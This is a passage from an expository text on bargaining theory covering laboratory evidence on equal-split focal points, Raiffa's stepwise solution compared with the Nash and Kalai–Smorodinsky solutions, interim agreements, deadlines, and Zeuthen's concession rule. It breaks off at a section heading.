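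In one of the games, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. With 50 tickets each, the players would win about 63 cents and $1.88 on average. A 75-25 split in favour of the player with the smaller prize would equalise their expected winnings at about 94 cents. Eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize stayed close to an even split of the tickets. In the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets than the other on average, or about 67 to 33. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements in such games tended to form two clusters, one at equal tickets and one at equal expected winnings, so the average does not describe a typical agreement.

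A follow-up experiment in 1981 expressed the prizes in chips, whose value in money could differ between the players. When players knew how many chips the other could win but not what the chips were worth, they went back to dividing the tickets about equally. Players could make the same arguments about chips that players in the earlier experiment could make about money, but the arguments no longer worked. According to Crawford, bargainers share a ranking of standards. They equalise money if they have the information to do so, otherwise tickets, and only then chips.

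### Knowledge of the prizes and failure to agree

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, examined whose knowledge mattered. One player had a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5. Fifty tickets each would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while a split of 20 to 80 would give each of them $4. All players knew their own prize, and the experimenters varied who knew both. They told half of the pairs exactly who knew what, and told the others only that their partner might or might not know their prize. Stanford University's *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives the share of pairs that failed to agree:

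| Who knew both prizes | Failures when both players knew who was informed | Failures when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Agreements clustered around 50–50, with a second cluster at 20–80 only when the $5 player knew the other player's prize. The $20 player's knowledge had little effect on the terms because that player had no reason to share it. According to Crawford, $20 players who alone knew both prizes usually refused to reveal their own. Many $5 players suspected they were being treated unfairly but settled for half the tickets.

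A second equal split did not by itself make failure much more likely. When both players knew who was informed, the failure rate was 14% if neither knew the other's prize and 17% if both did. The large increases, from 8% to 26% and 33%, came when players also had to guess what the other side knew. Roth attributes the worst case to a credibility problem. The $20 player doubts that the partner's prize is only $5, and the $5 player cannot tell whether this doubt is real or a tactic. In these pairs, the $5 players who knew both prizes got more tickets when they reached an agreement, but disagreements were frequent enough to cancel the gain.

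In a model Roth proposed in 1985, each player either insists on the equal split that suits them better or gives way. With prizes of $20 and $5, the $5 player can secure 50 tickets by giving way, or demand 80 and get them only if the other gives way. These choices are equally good if the $20 player gives way five times in eight. The $20 player is indifferent between a certain 20 tickets and a possible 50 if the $5 player gives way two times in five. At these rates, both insist in 3/8 × 3/5 of cases, or 22.5%, which lies between the failure rates of 17% and 26% observed when both players knew both prizes. Crawford adds that a larger experiment in 1988 found that the model could not fully explain how failure rates vary.

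Experience can determine which equal split people expect. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, used prizes of $40 and $10. According to the Stanford slides, subjects played 25 games and believed that all their opponents were people. In the first 15, computer opponents got one group used to an equal division of the tickets and another used to a division of roughly 20 to 80. Subjects then played others from their own group and could see the results of each opponent's last five games. Groups with different expectations obtained different payoffs, although the prizes and rules were the same. This supports Schelling more directly than a cluster at 50–50 does, because a general liking for equality would not explain the difference between the groups. A third party might also create such an expectation. Dickinson and Hunnicutt, in *Nonbinding Recommendations*,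 treat a recommended settlement as a possible focal point.

### Half of the whole or half of the remainder

Outside options create another pair of competing midpoints, as they did for the buyer who found a rival seller. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* calls the two rules "split-the-difference" and "deal-me-out". If two parties are dividing 80 and one could get x elsewhere, split-the-difference gives that party 40 + x/2, and deal-me-out gives it the larger of 40 and x.

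| Value of the outside option | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

The two rules agree when the option is worthless and when it is worth the whole sum. They differ most when it is worth half, where their predictions are a quarter of the sum apart. In the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, deal-me-out, the rule that follows from the alternating-offers model, predicted outcomes well compared with the conventional rule of splitting the difference. The parties therefore seem to divide the whole sum equally even when one of them has an option it would not actually take.

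An option not worth taking can still affect what people expect. The review by Isoni and colleagues describes a game in which two players had to choose the same one of two unequal divisions without communicating. They coordinated on the first player's preferred division 19% of the time. This rose to 63% when the first player could also have taken a smaller sum than either division offered. Having that option seems to have made the first player stand out.

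### Cues unrelated to the payoffs

Experimenters can separate expectations from a taste for equality by adding a cue that doesn't affect anyone's earnings. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues showed pairs of players a grid with a base for each player and discs worth money. Each player chose which discs to claim without communicating with the other. If both claimed any of the same discs, neither earned anything. In some games each player had a disc near their own base, and in others both discs were equally far from both bases. The table shows the players' expected total earnings as a percentage of the money available.

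| Values of the two discs | Each disc near one player | Discs equally far from both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

With discs worth £6 and £5, more than three quarters of players claimed the nearer one, including those for whom it was the less valuable. Schelling predicted this, but nearness helped less as the discs became more unequal, and with £10 and £1 it did not significantly improve coordination. In a 2008 experiment, players chose between two payoff distributions, and a ten-cent difference was enough to remove the benefit of a prominent label. When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose the one with the prominent label "X". When one player would get $5.10 and the other $5, only 52% did, and two players paired at random would have matched 38% of the time, less often than if they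 had tossed coins.

*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports a harder test with the same grids and 100 participants. This time, players kept the value of every disc that only they had claimed, even if they clashed over others. Claiming everything could therefore never leave a player worse off, but if both players did it, both got nothing. Across the 24 games, between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything, and the figure exceeded half in only four games. Most of the others claimed a share from the most equal division that used all the discs, and they favoured discs on their own side. Many people thus look for a division that would work for both players, but a pair can settle on one only if both players do so.

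### Conflicting claims and the cost of equality

Bargainers often have some reason to claim more than half. In a 1992 experiment described in the same review, each player received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and no other combination was worth anything. When the players held two aces each, 95% of them demanded £5. When one player had three aces and the other had one, splitting the money in proportion to aces would have given them £7.50 and £2.50, but about half of the players in each position still demanded £5. Another 24% of those with three aces asked for £6, a round number about halfway between £5 and £7.50.

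Such a compromise between two focal points works only if the other player demands no more than what is left. Of the players with three aces, 36% demanded either £6 or £7.50, while 48% of those with one ace demanded £5. If these players had been paired at random, at least 17% of the pairs would have demanded more than £10 in total.

Free discussion does not remove this problem. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, pairs took a quiz and then had ten minutes to bargain however they liked. Easy tests tend to make people overrate themselves relative to others, and 15% of pairs failed to agree after an easy quiz, compared with 4% after a hard one. Among pairs who took the easy quiz, 28% failed when there was little money to share, but when there was more, every pair agreed and most divided it equally.

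Equality can also conflict with efficiency. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* points out that players who can transfer money freely can choose whatever produces the largest total and then share it equally. Otherwise, they may have to give up either some of the total or an equal split. In a 2014 version of the disc experiment, players had 90 seconds to make and revise claims that both could see. They rarely left a disc unclaimed, even though two discs worth £6 and £5 can be divided equally only if nobody takes either. Among the divisions that used every disc, they looked for the most equal one, and the position of the discs affected only who got the larger share. Cues of the kind Schelling had in mind thus mattered less than efficiency and equality once people could exchange proposals.

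In the poker-chip experiment, pairs gave up 10 cents of their combined earnings to make them equal, but doing so also raised one player's earnings from 30 cents to 40, whereas leaving a disc on the table helps nobody. In the lottery games, a 20–80 split also lowers total expected winnings, from $12.50 to $8, but no other split of the tickets would be better for both players. The experiments suggest that bargainers will sacrifice part of the total to make one side better off, but seldom accept waste just to make outcomes equal.

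Uncertainty about the total adds another competing standard, since a division can be equal before or after the parties learn how much there is to share. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey studied pairs in which one party bore the risk, and found that disagreements became more frequent as the risk increased. When that party could choose between a safer and a riskier sum to bargain over, it tended to choose the riskier one only if an equal split was still possible once the total was known.

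### Fairness when the parties know less

Two parties can use an equal division of the surplus as a guide only if they know how large the surplus is. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, tested this with 374 subjects. The buyer's value for a good was either 70 or 90 and the seller's cost was either 10 or 30, all equally likely. The buyer made one offer, which the seller could accept or reject. Each side knew its own figure, and the experimenters varied whether it also knew the other's.

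The measure of inequality was the buyer's share of the surplus minus the seller's. Rejected offers and offers that favoured the seller counted as zero. Over the last ten of 30 rounds, inequality averaged 10.2 percentage points when both sides were fully informed, about 20 when one side did not know the other's figure, and 25.0 when neither did. Sellers accepted between 86% and 89% of offers throughout, so the missing information changed the division of the surplus but had little effect on the number of deals.

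Suppose a seller with a cost of 10 receives an offer of 40. The seller gains 30, while the buyer gains 30 if their value is 70 and 50 if it is 90. A seller who does not know the buyer's value can't tell a fair offer from an unfair one, and high-value buyers took advantage of this. When they knew the seller's cost but the seller did not know their value, they offered 6.8 less on average than when both sides were informed. Sellers made this easier by overestimating how often low offers came from low-value buyers. Sellers were also more forgiving when the buyer was uninformed, perhaps because the buyer might not have known that the offer was unfair.

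Buyers in this experiment could not follow up a rejected offer with a better one, so it shows how ignorance weakens an equal split as a focal point, but not what happens over a series of compromise offers. In real haggling, the parties can fall back on their latest offers, which both can see.

### When a midpoint is focal

In the sale of the machine, a price of 100 has a good chance of being focal if the seller and the buyer both know the two limits of 60 and 140, and each knows that the other does. Both measure their gains in money, so equal gains are simply equal amounts of money. If the buyer's limit is private, the seller cannot recognise 100 as the midpoint. If the buyer can point out that a similar machine recently sold for 85, that price is also conspicuous, and the seller may not know whether to believe the claim. The midpoint held up best in the laboratory when the parties had one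 scale of measurement, common information and no rival standard of equality.

These experiments all had two parties, and adding a third makes the conditions harder to meet. Suppose a player with a $10 prize joins the $20 and $5 players. An equal division of the tickets gives each player a third. Equal expected winnings require about 57 tickets for the $5 player, 29 for the $10 player and 14 for the $20 player, so the newcomer would join the $20 player in preferring equal tickets. If the newcomer's prize were $6, equal expected winnings would require 48, 40 and 12 tickets, and the newcomer would side with the $5 player. Any of the three can still block an agreement, so the majority cannot impose its version of equality. If only the $5 player knows all the prizes, he or she has to convince two people who each have reason to doubt the claim.

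## Using each compromise as the new starting point

The parties can treat a compromise as an interim agreement, which takes effect and becomes the disagreement point for bargaining toward something better. Howard Raiffa built a solution on this idea in 1951, at about the time Nash published his own. It addresses a weakness of averaging the parties' best outcomes, which leaves gains unclaimed when the frontier is curved or has corners.

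### Raiffa's steps

Suppose n parties have provisionally settled on a point x, which at the start is the disagreement point d. For each party i, let mᵢ(x) be the most it could get while all the others keep what x gives them. Every party then receives 1/n of its possible gain:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + (mᵢ(x) − xᵢ)/n

The new point is the average of n feasible agreements, each giving a different party as much as it can get, so the new point is feasible too. The parties repeat the calculation from there, and the limit of the resulting points is the discrete Raiffa solution.

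The sale of the machine takes only one step, because the average of the parties' best outcomes, a price of 100, is already on the frontier. Driesen, Eccles and Wegner note in *A non-cooperative foundation for the continuous Raiffa solution* (2017) that Raiffa's method always divides the surplus equally when utility is transferable. Later steps matter only when one party's loss does not equal another's gain.

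Further steps matter for the risk-averse seller, who values a money gain of x at √x. The first step gives the buyer 40 and the seller the equivalent of a guaranteed 20, which leaves 20 of the surplus unclaimed. From there, the seller could get up to 40 and the buyer up to 60. The second step moves each of them halfway to that maximum in utility, which gives the seller about 29.1 and the buyer 50 and leaves 0.86 unclaimed. A third step leaves less than a cent. The price ends at about 89.57, compared with 86.67 under the Nash solution. The leftover shrinks so fast because a short piece of a smooth frontier is almost straight, and on a straight frontier one step divides the whole surplus.

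### Do the steps always reach the frontier?

No party's payoff falls from one step to the next, and the payoffs are bounded, so they converge to some point. The usual proof that this point is efficient assumes that every boundary point of S is Pareto optimal, as Driesen and colleagues also do. A limit below the frontier would then lie in the interior of S, where every party has room to gain some amount ε. Every party would also have room to gain at least ε/2 at all points close enough to the limit, so each late step would raise its payoff by at least ε/(2n). Payoffs that keep rising by at least a fixed amount cannot converge, so the limit must be on the frontier.

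The condition rules out flat walls, such as a cap on one party's payoff that applies even when the others could still gain. *Generalized Raiffa Solutions* (Diskin, Koppel and Samet, 2011) gives a three-party counterexample to continuity, and a set with a flat wall shows how continuity can fail. Suppose the first two parties can reach any payoffs on or inside a quarter-circle of radius 1, with nothing for the third. Add one agreement worth (0.6, 0.8, 1), all lotteries over these outcomes, and every outcome that gives somebody less and nobody more. The point (0.6, 0.8) lies on the arc. If the first two parties already hold exactly those payoffs, the third can get 1. If they hold the payoffs of any other point on the arc, however close, the third cannot get anything, because a lottery that included the extra agreement would put the first two inside the arc. The steps therefore lead from a baseline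 of (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 1), but no party can gain from a neighbouring baseline on the arc.

A tiny change in the starting point can therefore greatly change the settlement, but only with three or more parties. With two, each party's best outcome depends only on the other's payoff, and the edge of a closed convex set in the plane has no jumps of this kind.

Despite a jump of this kind, the steps still converge to an efficient point, both from (0, 0, 0) in the same set and in any bargaining problem where parties can always accept less. If one party could still gain ε at the limit while the others kept their payoffs, it could also have gained at least ε at every earlier step, because the others had no more then than at the limit. Each step would therefore have given it at least ε/n, which again contradicts convergence. And if no party can gain alone, no group can gain together, because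 all but one of its members could decline their gains. The boundary condition is needed for continuity, but not for the efficiency of the discrete steps.

### A two-party example with five answers

In one two-party problem, the feasible payoffs form a polygon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1). Each party can get at most 1. The second party is in the stronger position because it can get its maximum even when the first gets 1/2.

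The first step goes to (1/2, 1/2). If the second party keeps its half, the first can get at most 3/4, and if the first keeps its half, the second can still get 1. The midpoint of these two outcomes is (5/8, 3/4), which lies on the frontier, so the process ends after two steps.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky characterised in 1975, uses the same information only once. It follows a straight line from the disagreement point towards the point at which every party would have its best outcome, and stops at the last feasible point, here (2/3, 2/3). Raiffa's procedure starts along the same line but recalculates the best outcomes after each step, so its result reflects the second party's advantage. The Nash solution, (1/2, 1), favours that party most.

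Raiffa also proposed a continuous version, in which the steps become infinitesimally small. At every moment the parties' payoffs rise in proportion to what each could still gain. If y = f(x) is the frontier, the path satisfies

dy/dx = (f(x) − y) / (f⁻¹(y) − x)

In the polygon, the path leaves the origin at a slope of 1 and bends upwards, because the first party's possible gain shrinks faster than the second's. It passes through (1/2, 0.632), then runs straight at a slope of 2 to about (0.592, 0.816).

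Diskin, Koppel and Samet defined a family of generalised Raiffa solutions between the discrete and continuous versions. Each step covers a fraction p of the full step, so each of the n parties receives p/n of its possible gain. Setting p = 1 gives the discrete solution, and as p approaches 0 the solution approaches the continuous one.

| Solution | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.667 | 0.667 |
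| Discrete Raiffa | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Generalised Raiffa, p = ½ | 0.605 | 0.789 |
| Continuous Raiffa | 0.592 | 0.816 |
| Nash | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The size of the steps therefore affects the final terms as well as the speed of agreement. Smaller steps help the second party here because the parties take its advantage into account sooner. If two people agree to "keep meeting halfway", they haven't settled the outcome until they also agree how far each interim deal goes.

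*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, by Stefan Steinerberger, measures how much the choice of solution can matter for two parties. It scales utility so that disagreement gives each party 0 and its best outcome gives it 1, then looks for the problem in which two solutions are furthest apart. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky differ by at most 0.372, and they differ most in the polygon above. The largest distance from continuous Raiffa is about 0.206 for Nash and about 0.192 for Kalai–Smorodinsky. The paper derives the first figure exactly. It finds the other two by numerical search, after an argument reduces the worst case to a few parameters.

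These distances are modest compared with some others. A rule that maximises the sum of the scaled utilities can end up 0.707 away from Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, because it may give everything to one party for a slightly larger total. Still, 0.2 is a lot to lose when a party's whole range runs from 0 to 1. In the problem that separates Nash from continuous Raiffa most, the first party gets 1 under Nash and about 0.82 under Raiffa. The figures are for two parties only and do not cover the discrete steps.

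Kalai and Smorodinsky argued for their solution on the grounds that a party should not lose when its opportunities improve. Suppose either party could get 1 while the other gets nothing, or they could agree on (0.75, 0.75). The Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Raiffa's discrete steps all lead to that agreement. Now suppose (1, 0.7) also becomes available. For any given payoff to the first party, the second can get at least as much as before and sometimes more. Yet the Nash solution cuts the second party's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both payoffs to about 0.77. Raiffa's discrete steps end at about (0.896, 0.731), so they also reduce the second party's payoff, but by less than the Nash solution does.

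Economists have sometimes confused Raiffa's procedure with the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme. Trockel (2009), in *An Axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa Solution*, points out that Martin Shubik's 1984 textbook called the two essentially the same and used Raiffa's steps to illustrate the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme, although they give different results even in Shubik's own example. Trockel partly blames Raiffa's 1953 paper, whose discussion of four solutions was hard to follow.

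### A third party with no conflict

With three parties, the equal weight of 1/n has an odd effect. Suppose the first two must share a total of 1, while the third can get up to 1 without reducing what the others can get. The feasible payoffs are those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 1.

Each step gives every party a third of the most it could still gain. From (0, 0, 0), each party could gain 1, so the first step leads to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first two parties now have 1/3 left between them, which either could take in full, while the third could still gain 2/3. The next two points are therefore (4/9, 4/9, 5/9) and (13/27, 13/27, 19/27), and the sequence converges to (1/2, 1/2, 1).

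The third party approaches its final payoff most slowly. Each step gives every party a third of the remainder it draws on, even though nobody else draws on the third party's. The first two share a remainder, so each step uses up two thirds of it, but only one third of the third party's. The first two come within 1% of their final payoffs after five steps, and the third needs twelve.

The final terms are the same as under the Nash solution, so the delay does not hurt the third party if the process runs to the end and only the final agreement counts. But if the parties stop after two steps, the first two have 89% of what they would eventually get and the third has 56%. A party in this position would do better to ask for its uncontested gain at the start.

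It would do worse still under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The parties would move along the line of equal fractions and stop at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) because the first two could go no further, even though the third could gain another half without taking anything from them. The solution is efficient for two parties in an ordinary bargaining problem, but with three it can leave gains unclaimed, unlike Raiffa's steps.

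Repeated compromise can also lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as it does in de Clippel's three-party example. The average of the parties' best outcomes there is (5, 5, 3.33). From that point, the first two parties could each gain up to 2.5 more, and the third up to 1.67. Giving each party a third of its possible gain brings them to (5.83, 5.83, 3.89), and repeating this step converges to (6, 6, 4). The Nash solution gives the third party only 3.33.

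### What singles out this procedure

For two parties, Trockel gives conditions that only the discrete Raiffa solution satisfies. Three of them are Nash's conditions on efficiency, symmetry and units of utility, which are enough to fix the outcome at the midpoint when the frontier is straight.

The fourth condition extends the solution from problems with straight frontiers to others. It starts with the largest problem inside S that has the same disagreement point and a straight frontier. For two parties, this is the triangle whose corners are the disagreement point and each party's best outcome. The solution to this smaller problem becomes the new disagreement point, and the process repeats. The proof of the Nash solution uses a similar step, but with a straight-edged set that contains S. Trockel concludes that Raiffa's solution needs no new idea of fairness, only repeated use of the three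 standard conditions.

That is true of the mathematics, but the fourth condition also makes a substantial assumption about bargaining. It assumes that a partial deal replaces the original disagreement point, which then has no further effect on the terms. Someone who thinks the terms should depend on where the parties stood before they signed anything has no reason to accept this condition.

Diskin, Koppel and Samet characterise their whole family in terms of two rules, one that picks the next step and one that picks the final settlement. Both rules treat symmetric parties alike and do not depend on the units of utility, and taking a step never changes where the process ends. Trockel's *Robustness of Intermediate Agreements for the Discrete Raiffa Solution* gives a counterexample to a proposition that Nejat Anbarci and Ching-Jen Sun published in 2013, and replaces it with a modified version.

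### Settled at once or never

*What if Achilles and the tortoise were to bargain?* (Samet, 2009) describes a version of Zeno's paradox that arises with interim agreements. Zeno argued that a runner can never arrive because some distance always remains. A runner does arrive, since each remaining stretch takes less time than the last, but negotiators may not settle each smaller difference any faster. Samet cites Parkinson's law of triviality, the observation that committees spend at least as much time on small matters as on large ones.

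The argument rests on two assumptions, restarting and rescaling. Restarting means that what the parties do next depends only on the problem that remains. Rescaling means that they should treat a smaller copy of a problem like the original. The utilities in the standard model have no natural zero or unit, so the copy is the same problem in different units.

A linear problem, such as dividing 80 between the seller and the buyer, is settled either at once or never. If the first interim agreement leaves a fraction r of the surplus undivided, what remains is a smaller copy of the original problem, so the next agreement leaves a fraction r of that. After k agreements, rᵏ of the surplus is left, which is zero only if r is zero. The same reasoning applies if the parties make progress continuously. If a fraction s remains after an hour, s² remains after two hours and s³ after three.

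Raiffa's full steps, which settle the sale in a single move, belong to the first of the two cases. Each of n parties receives 1/n of the whole remaining surplus, so the shares add up to all of it and r is zero. The generalised steps belong to the second case. With p = ½, the seller and the buyer divide 40, then 20, then 10, and each step leaves as much as it has just divided. The polygon shows both cases in turn. Once the steps reach (1/2, 1/2), the part that remains is a triangle. A full step settles it immediately, while half steps always leave some of it undivided.

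Driesen and colleagues show that the continuous path, too, stays strictly inside the feasible set at every finite time and reaches the frontier only in the limit, whatever the shape of the frontier.

How much this matters depends on how long each round of talks takes. After thirteen half steps, less than one cent of the 80 is unsettled, which is too little to justify another meeting. But if each round takes a month, the parties spend more than a year on a problem they could have settled in an afternoon. The theorem is a reason to avoid interim agreements when the parties already know how they would divide the whole.

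### Deadlines

With a deadline, the parties can still finish if they base the share they divide in each round on the number of rounds left. Suppose they have 80 to divide over four rounds. They hand out a quarter of 80, then a third of the remaining 60, then half of 40, and finally all of the last 20, so they divide 20 in each round. In continuous time, the fraction of the remainder they divide per unit of time is 1 divided by the time left, which grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

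Fixing the number of rounds in advance avoids Samet's theorem by dropping the restarting assumption. With 40 still to divide, the parties hand out 20 if two rounds remain and 8 if five remain. The number of rounds left gives the problem a scale that the utilities do not provide. However, nothing forces the parties to follow such a schedule, and if they can extend the deadline, the original problem returns.

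Games with deadlines also help explain why rational parties might arrive at Raiffa's solution. Driesen and colleagues describe one that Roger Myerson published in 1991. Two parties have a fixed number of rounds, and a coin toss in each round decides who makes a proposal. Waiting doesn't reduce their payoffs, but if they haven't agreed by the end of the last round, they get the disagreement payoffs.

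The game is easiest to solve backward from the last round. In that round, whoever wins the toss can take its best outcome, so before the toss each party expects the average of its best outcome and its disagreement payoff. These expected payoffs are Raiffa's first step. In the round before, the party that loses the toss will reject any offer worth less than it expects from the last round, so the winner proposes the outcome it likes best among those the loser will accept. Averaging over the toss gives Raiffa's second step. In the polygon, the parties expect (1/2, 1/2) with one round left and (5/8, 3/4) with two. With three rounds left, neither party can do better than to propose (5/8, 3/4), and they agree on it at once. In general, as the number of rounds grows, the expected payoffs converge to the discrete Raiffa solution.

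The steps here run backwards in time. Each intermediate point is what the parties would expect if they were closer to the deadline, and nobody signs an interim agreement. In every equilibrium of a related game by Trockel, one party proposes exactly the Raiffa solution in the first stage and the other accepts it.

Driesen and colleagues do the same for the continuous version, with any number of parties. A party that rejects an offer becomes the next proposer, but it must wait a random length of time before making its own offer, and the deadline may come first. If a party rejects an offer with time τ left, its expected payoff is exactly what the continuous path gives it after time τ. As the deadline moves further away, the expected payoffs approach the continuous Raiffa solution.

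If some parties get to speak more often than others, the result is a weighted solution in which each party's payoff rises at its own rate. In the sale, a seller who got to speak twice as often as the buyer would receive two thirds of the surplus, at a price of about 113. So the equal weights in Raiffa's formula correspond to equal chances to speak, and a chair or a procedural rule can easily change those chances.

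Such games give a reason to expect Raiffa's terms, but they are not evidence that people reach those terms through a series of partial deals. To reach them that way, the parties have to sign each deal and treat it as the new baseline.

### Do parties accept each step as the new baseline?

*Paths to the Frontier* (Acharya and Ortner, 2021) models two parties who live under their interim agreements. The model is meant for climate talks, trade negotiations and complex legislation, where nobody can see the whole frontier and the parties find improvements one at a time. In each period, they receive a random proposal that would make both better off than the current agreement. If both accept, the proposal becomes the new status quo and determines their payoffs until they replace it. If either refuses, the old agreement stays.

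In the equilibria that the paper concentrates on, the parties reject many proposals that would benefit them both. Suppose each party expects to get 40% of whatever surplus remains, and values a gain one period later at 0.9 of the same gain now. In the sale, a proposal would give the seller 20 and the buyer 10. It would use up 30 of the surplus, from which the buyer was expecting to get 12 in the future, worth 10.8 today. The buyer rejects the proposal because 10 now is less than the 10.8 it would give up. The seller might promise to make up for the loss later, but would have no reason to keep that promise once the new baseline is in place.

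As a result, the parties accept only proposals that benefit them by similar amounts. While they wait for such proposals, they lose gains that both could have had. Their early agreements also affect the final terms, because no one can take back an advantage that has become part of the status quo.

As the parties become very patient, the range of acceptable proposals narrows to a line. If the proposals come from a smooth distribution, this line leads to an equal split and coincides with Raiffa's path. This is good support for the idea that people who must live with each step will insist on balanced steps. But the result covers only a straight frontier, where Raiffa's path is a line of equal gains, so it does not show that parties facing a curved frontier would follow his recalculated proportions. It also assumes that the parties consider only the current status quo. If their behaviour can depend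 on the whole history of the talks, very patient parties can end up with any feasible division.

A full Raiffa step is harder to defend when one party has to move first. In Compte and Jehiel's *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations* (1995), the parties take turns making concessions they cannot withdraw. Either party can instead call in an arbitrator, at a cost of c to each side. The arbitrator lets past concessions stand and divides the rest equally, so every concession improves the other side's fallback.

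The paper proves that conceding more than 4c at one time is never worthwhile, where c is each party's cost of arbitration. Suppose a seller and a buyer are dividing a surplus of 80, and arbitration costs each of them 4. Before any concessions, the seller can call the arbitrator and get 40 − 4 = 36. If the seller concedes 30 instead, the buyer can call the arbitrator and get the 30 plus half of the remaining 50, less the cost, which is 30 + 25 − 4 = 51. Since 36 and 51 add up to more than 80, the seller can no longer expect 36 and would have done better to call the arbitrator. The largest concession that avoids this is 16, since 36 + (16 + 32 − 4) = 80. Settling without the arbitrator therefore takes at least five concessions, and the delay makes the settlement worth less to both parties. When arbitration is too costly for anyone to use, two patient parties settle in two concessions, each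 of about half the surplus.

In some positions, neither side wants to concede first, because each can credibly wait for the other. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) extends the reasoning beyond arbitration, finding that concessions have to be gradual whenever they improve the other party's outside option and using that option wastes part of the gain. Both papers study one-sided concessions, whereas a Raiffa step benefits everyone at once, so their results do not count against signing a balanced package. The results do suggest that parties will not reach the midpoint through large unilateral concessions, even when they have agreed that past concessions stand.

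Governments cut tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in a series of rounds, knowing that each agreement would be the baseline for the next. Chan (2018), in *Gradualism in the GATT*, quotes John Evans, a former member of the American delegation, who observed that when further rounds are coming, a country's tariff "has value as bargaining counter". A country that cuts its tariff now has less to trade away later. Chan argues that early participants may therefore move slowly and offer smaller concessions than they otherwise would. Raiffa's procedure takes the feasible set and the best outcomes as given, so it does not account for a party holding something back to improve its position at the next step.

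Small steps can still help when the parties mainly doubt that the others will do their part. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which a group succeeded only if every member contributed. Groups whose required contribution rose slowly were more likely to cooperate at a high level than groups that started there. The members had no conflict over shares, however, so the experiment is evidence about trust rather than about dividing a surplus.

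With three or more parties, some may also stop agreeing to further steps before others do. In the example where only the first two parties are in conflict, each of them has 1/54 left to gain after three steps, while the third has 8/27, sixteen times as much. If attending another round reduces each party's payoff by 0.02, the first two will not come, even though they would lose nothing else by agreeing. The third party then loses almost 30% of its payoff unless it can compensate them for attending.

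## What counts as a concession when there are several parties

Raiffa's steps raise every party's payoff at once, so nobody has to decide who gives way. In most negotiations, though, the parties hold rival offers, and the talks advance only when someone replaces an offer with one that others like better. Such a change is clearly a concession when there are two parties, but with three, the new offer may please one opponent and be worse for another, so it is not obvious whether it counts as one.

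### Zeuthen's rule for two parties

Zeuthen's theory of wage bargaining says which of two parties should give way next. Each party compares what it would lose by accepting the other side's offer with what it would lose if the talks broke down. With gains counted from the disagreement point, the comparison is a ratio:

(gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer

Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, describes this ratio as a party's willingness to risk conflict. The party with the lower ratio concedes, and if the ratios are equal, both do.

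Suppose the seller of the machine asks 130 and the buyer offers 80. The seller would gain 70 at a price of 130 and 20 at 80, so the seller's ratio is 50/70, or 0.71. The buyer would gain 60 at 80 and 10 at 130, so the buyer's ratio is 50/60, or 0.83. The seller should concede because the seller's ratio is lower.

Harsanyi's reading makes the ratio less arbitrary. If the seller holds out and the buyer refuses with probability p, the seller can expect 70 × (1 − p). Accepting the buyer's offer is worth 20 for certain. Holding out is better only if p is below 5/7, which is the seller's ratio. The party with the lower ratio can tolerate less risk of a breakdown.

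Three lines of algebra show why the rule leads to the Nash solution. Let u₁(x₂) be the first party's gain from the second party's offer, and so on. The first party concedes when

1 − u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁) ≤ 1 − u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂)

u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂) ≤ u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁)

u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₁) ≤ u₁(x₂) × u₂(x₂)

The last line compares the two offers by the product of both parties' gains. The party whose offer has the lower product concedes, and if it concedes enough to pass the turn to the other side, its new offer has the higher product. In the sale, with prices in multiples of 5 and each concession just large enough to pass the turn, the talks go as follows.

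| Seller asks | Buyer offers | Product at seller's price | Product at buyer's price | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 80 | 700 | 1,200 | Seller |
| 115 | 80 | 1,375 | 1,200 | Buyer |
| 115 | 90 | 1,375 | 1,500 | Seller |
| 105 | 90 | 1,575 | 1,500 | Buyer |
| 105 | 100 | 1,575 | 1,600 | Seller |
| 100 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,600 | Deal |

If the two had instead kept halving the gap from the same opening offers, with the seller moving first, they would have ended near 96.7. Zeuthen's rule removes the effect of those offers and of who moves first, but it requires each side to know the other's gains as well as its own.

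It also has a weak point just before agreement. When both ratios are equal, both parties should concede, but either could do better by keeping its offer while the other concedes. Endriss describes a simpler procedure that avoids this. Each party submits a single offer, and the offer with the largest product of gains wins. A party can then do no better than to submit its favourite among the offers with the largest possible product. This works for any number of parties, as long as someone can calculate the products. Endriss studies concessions anyway, because they are closer to how people negotiate.

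### Seven kinds of concession

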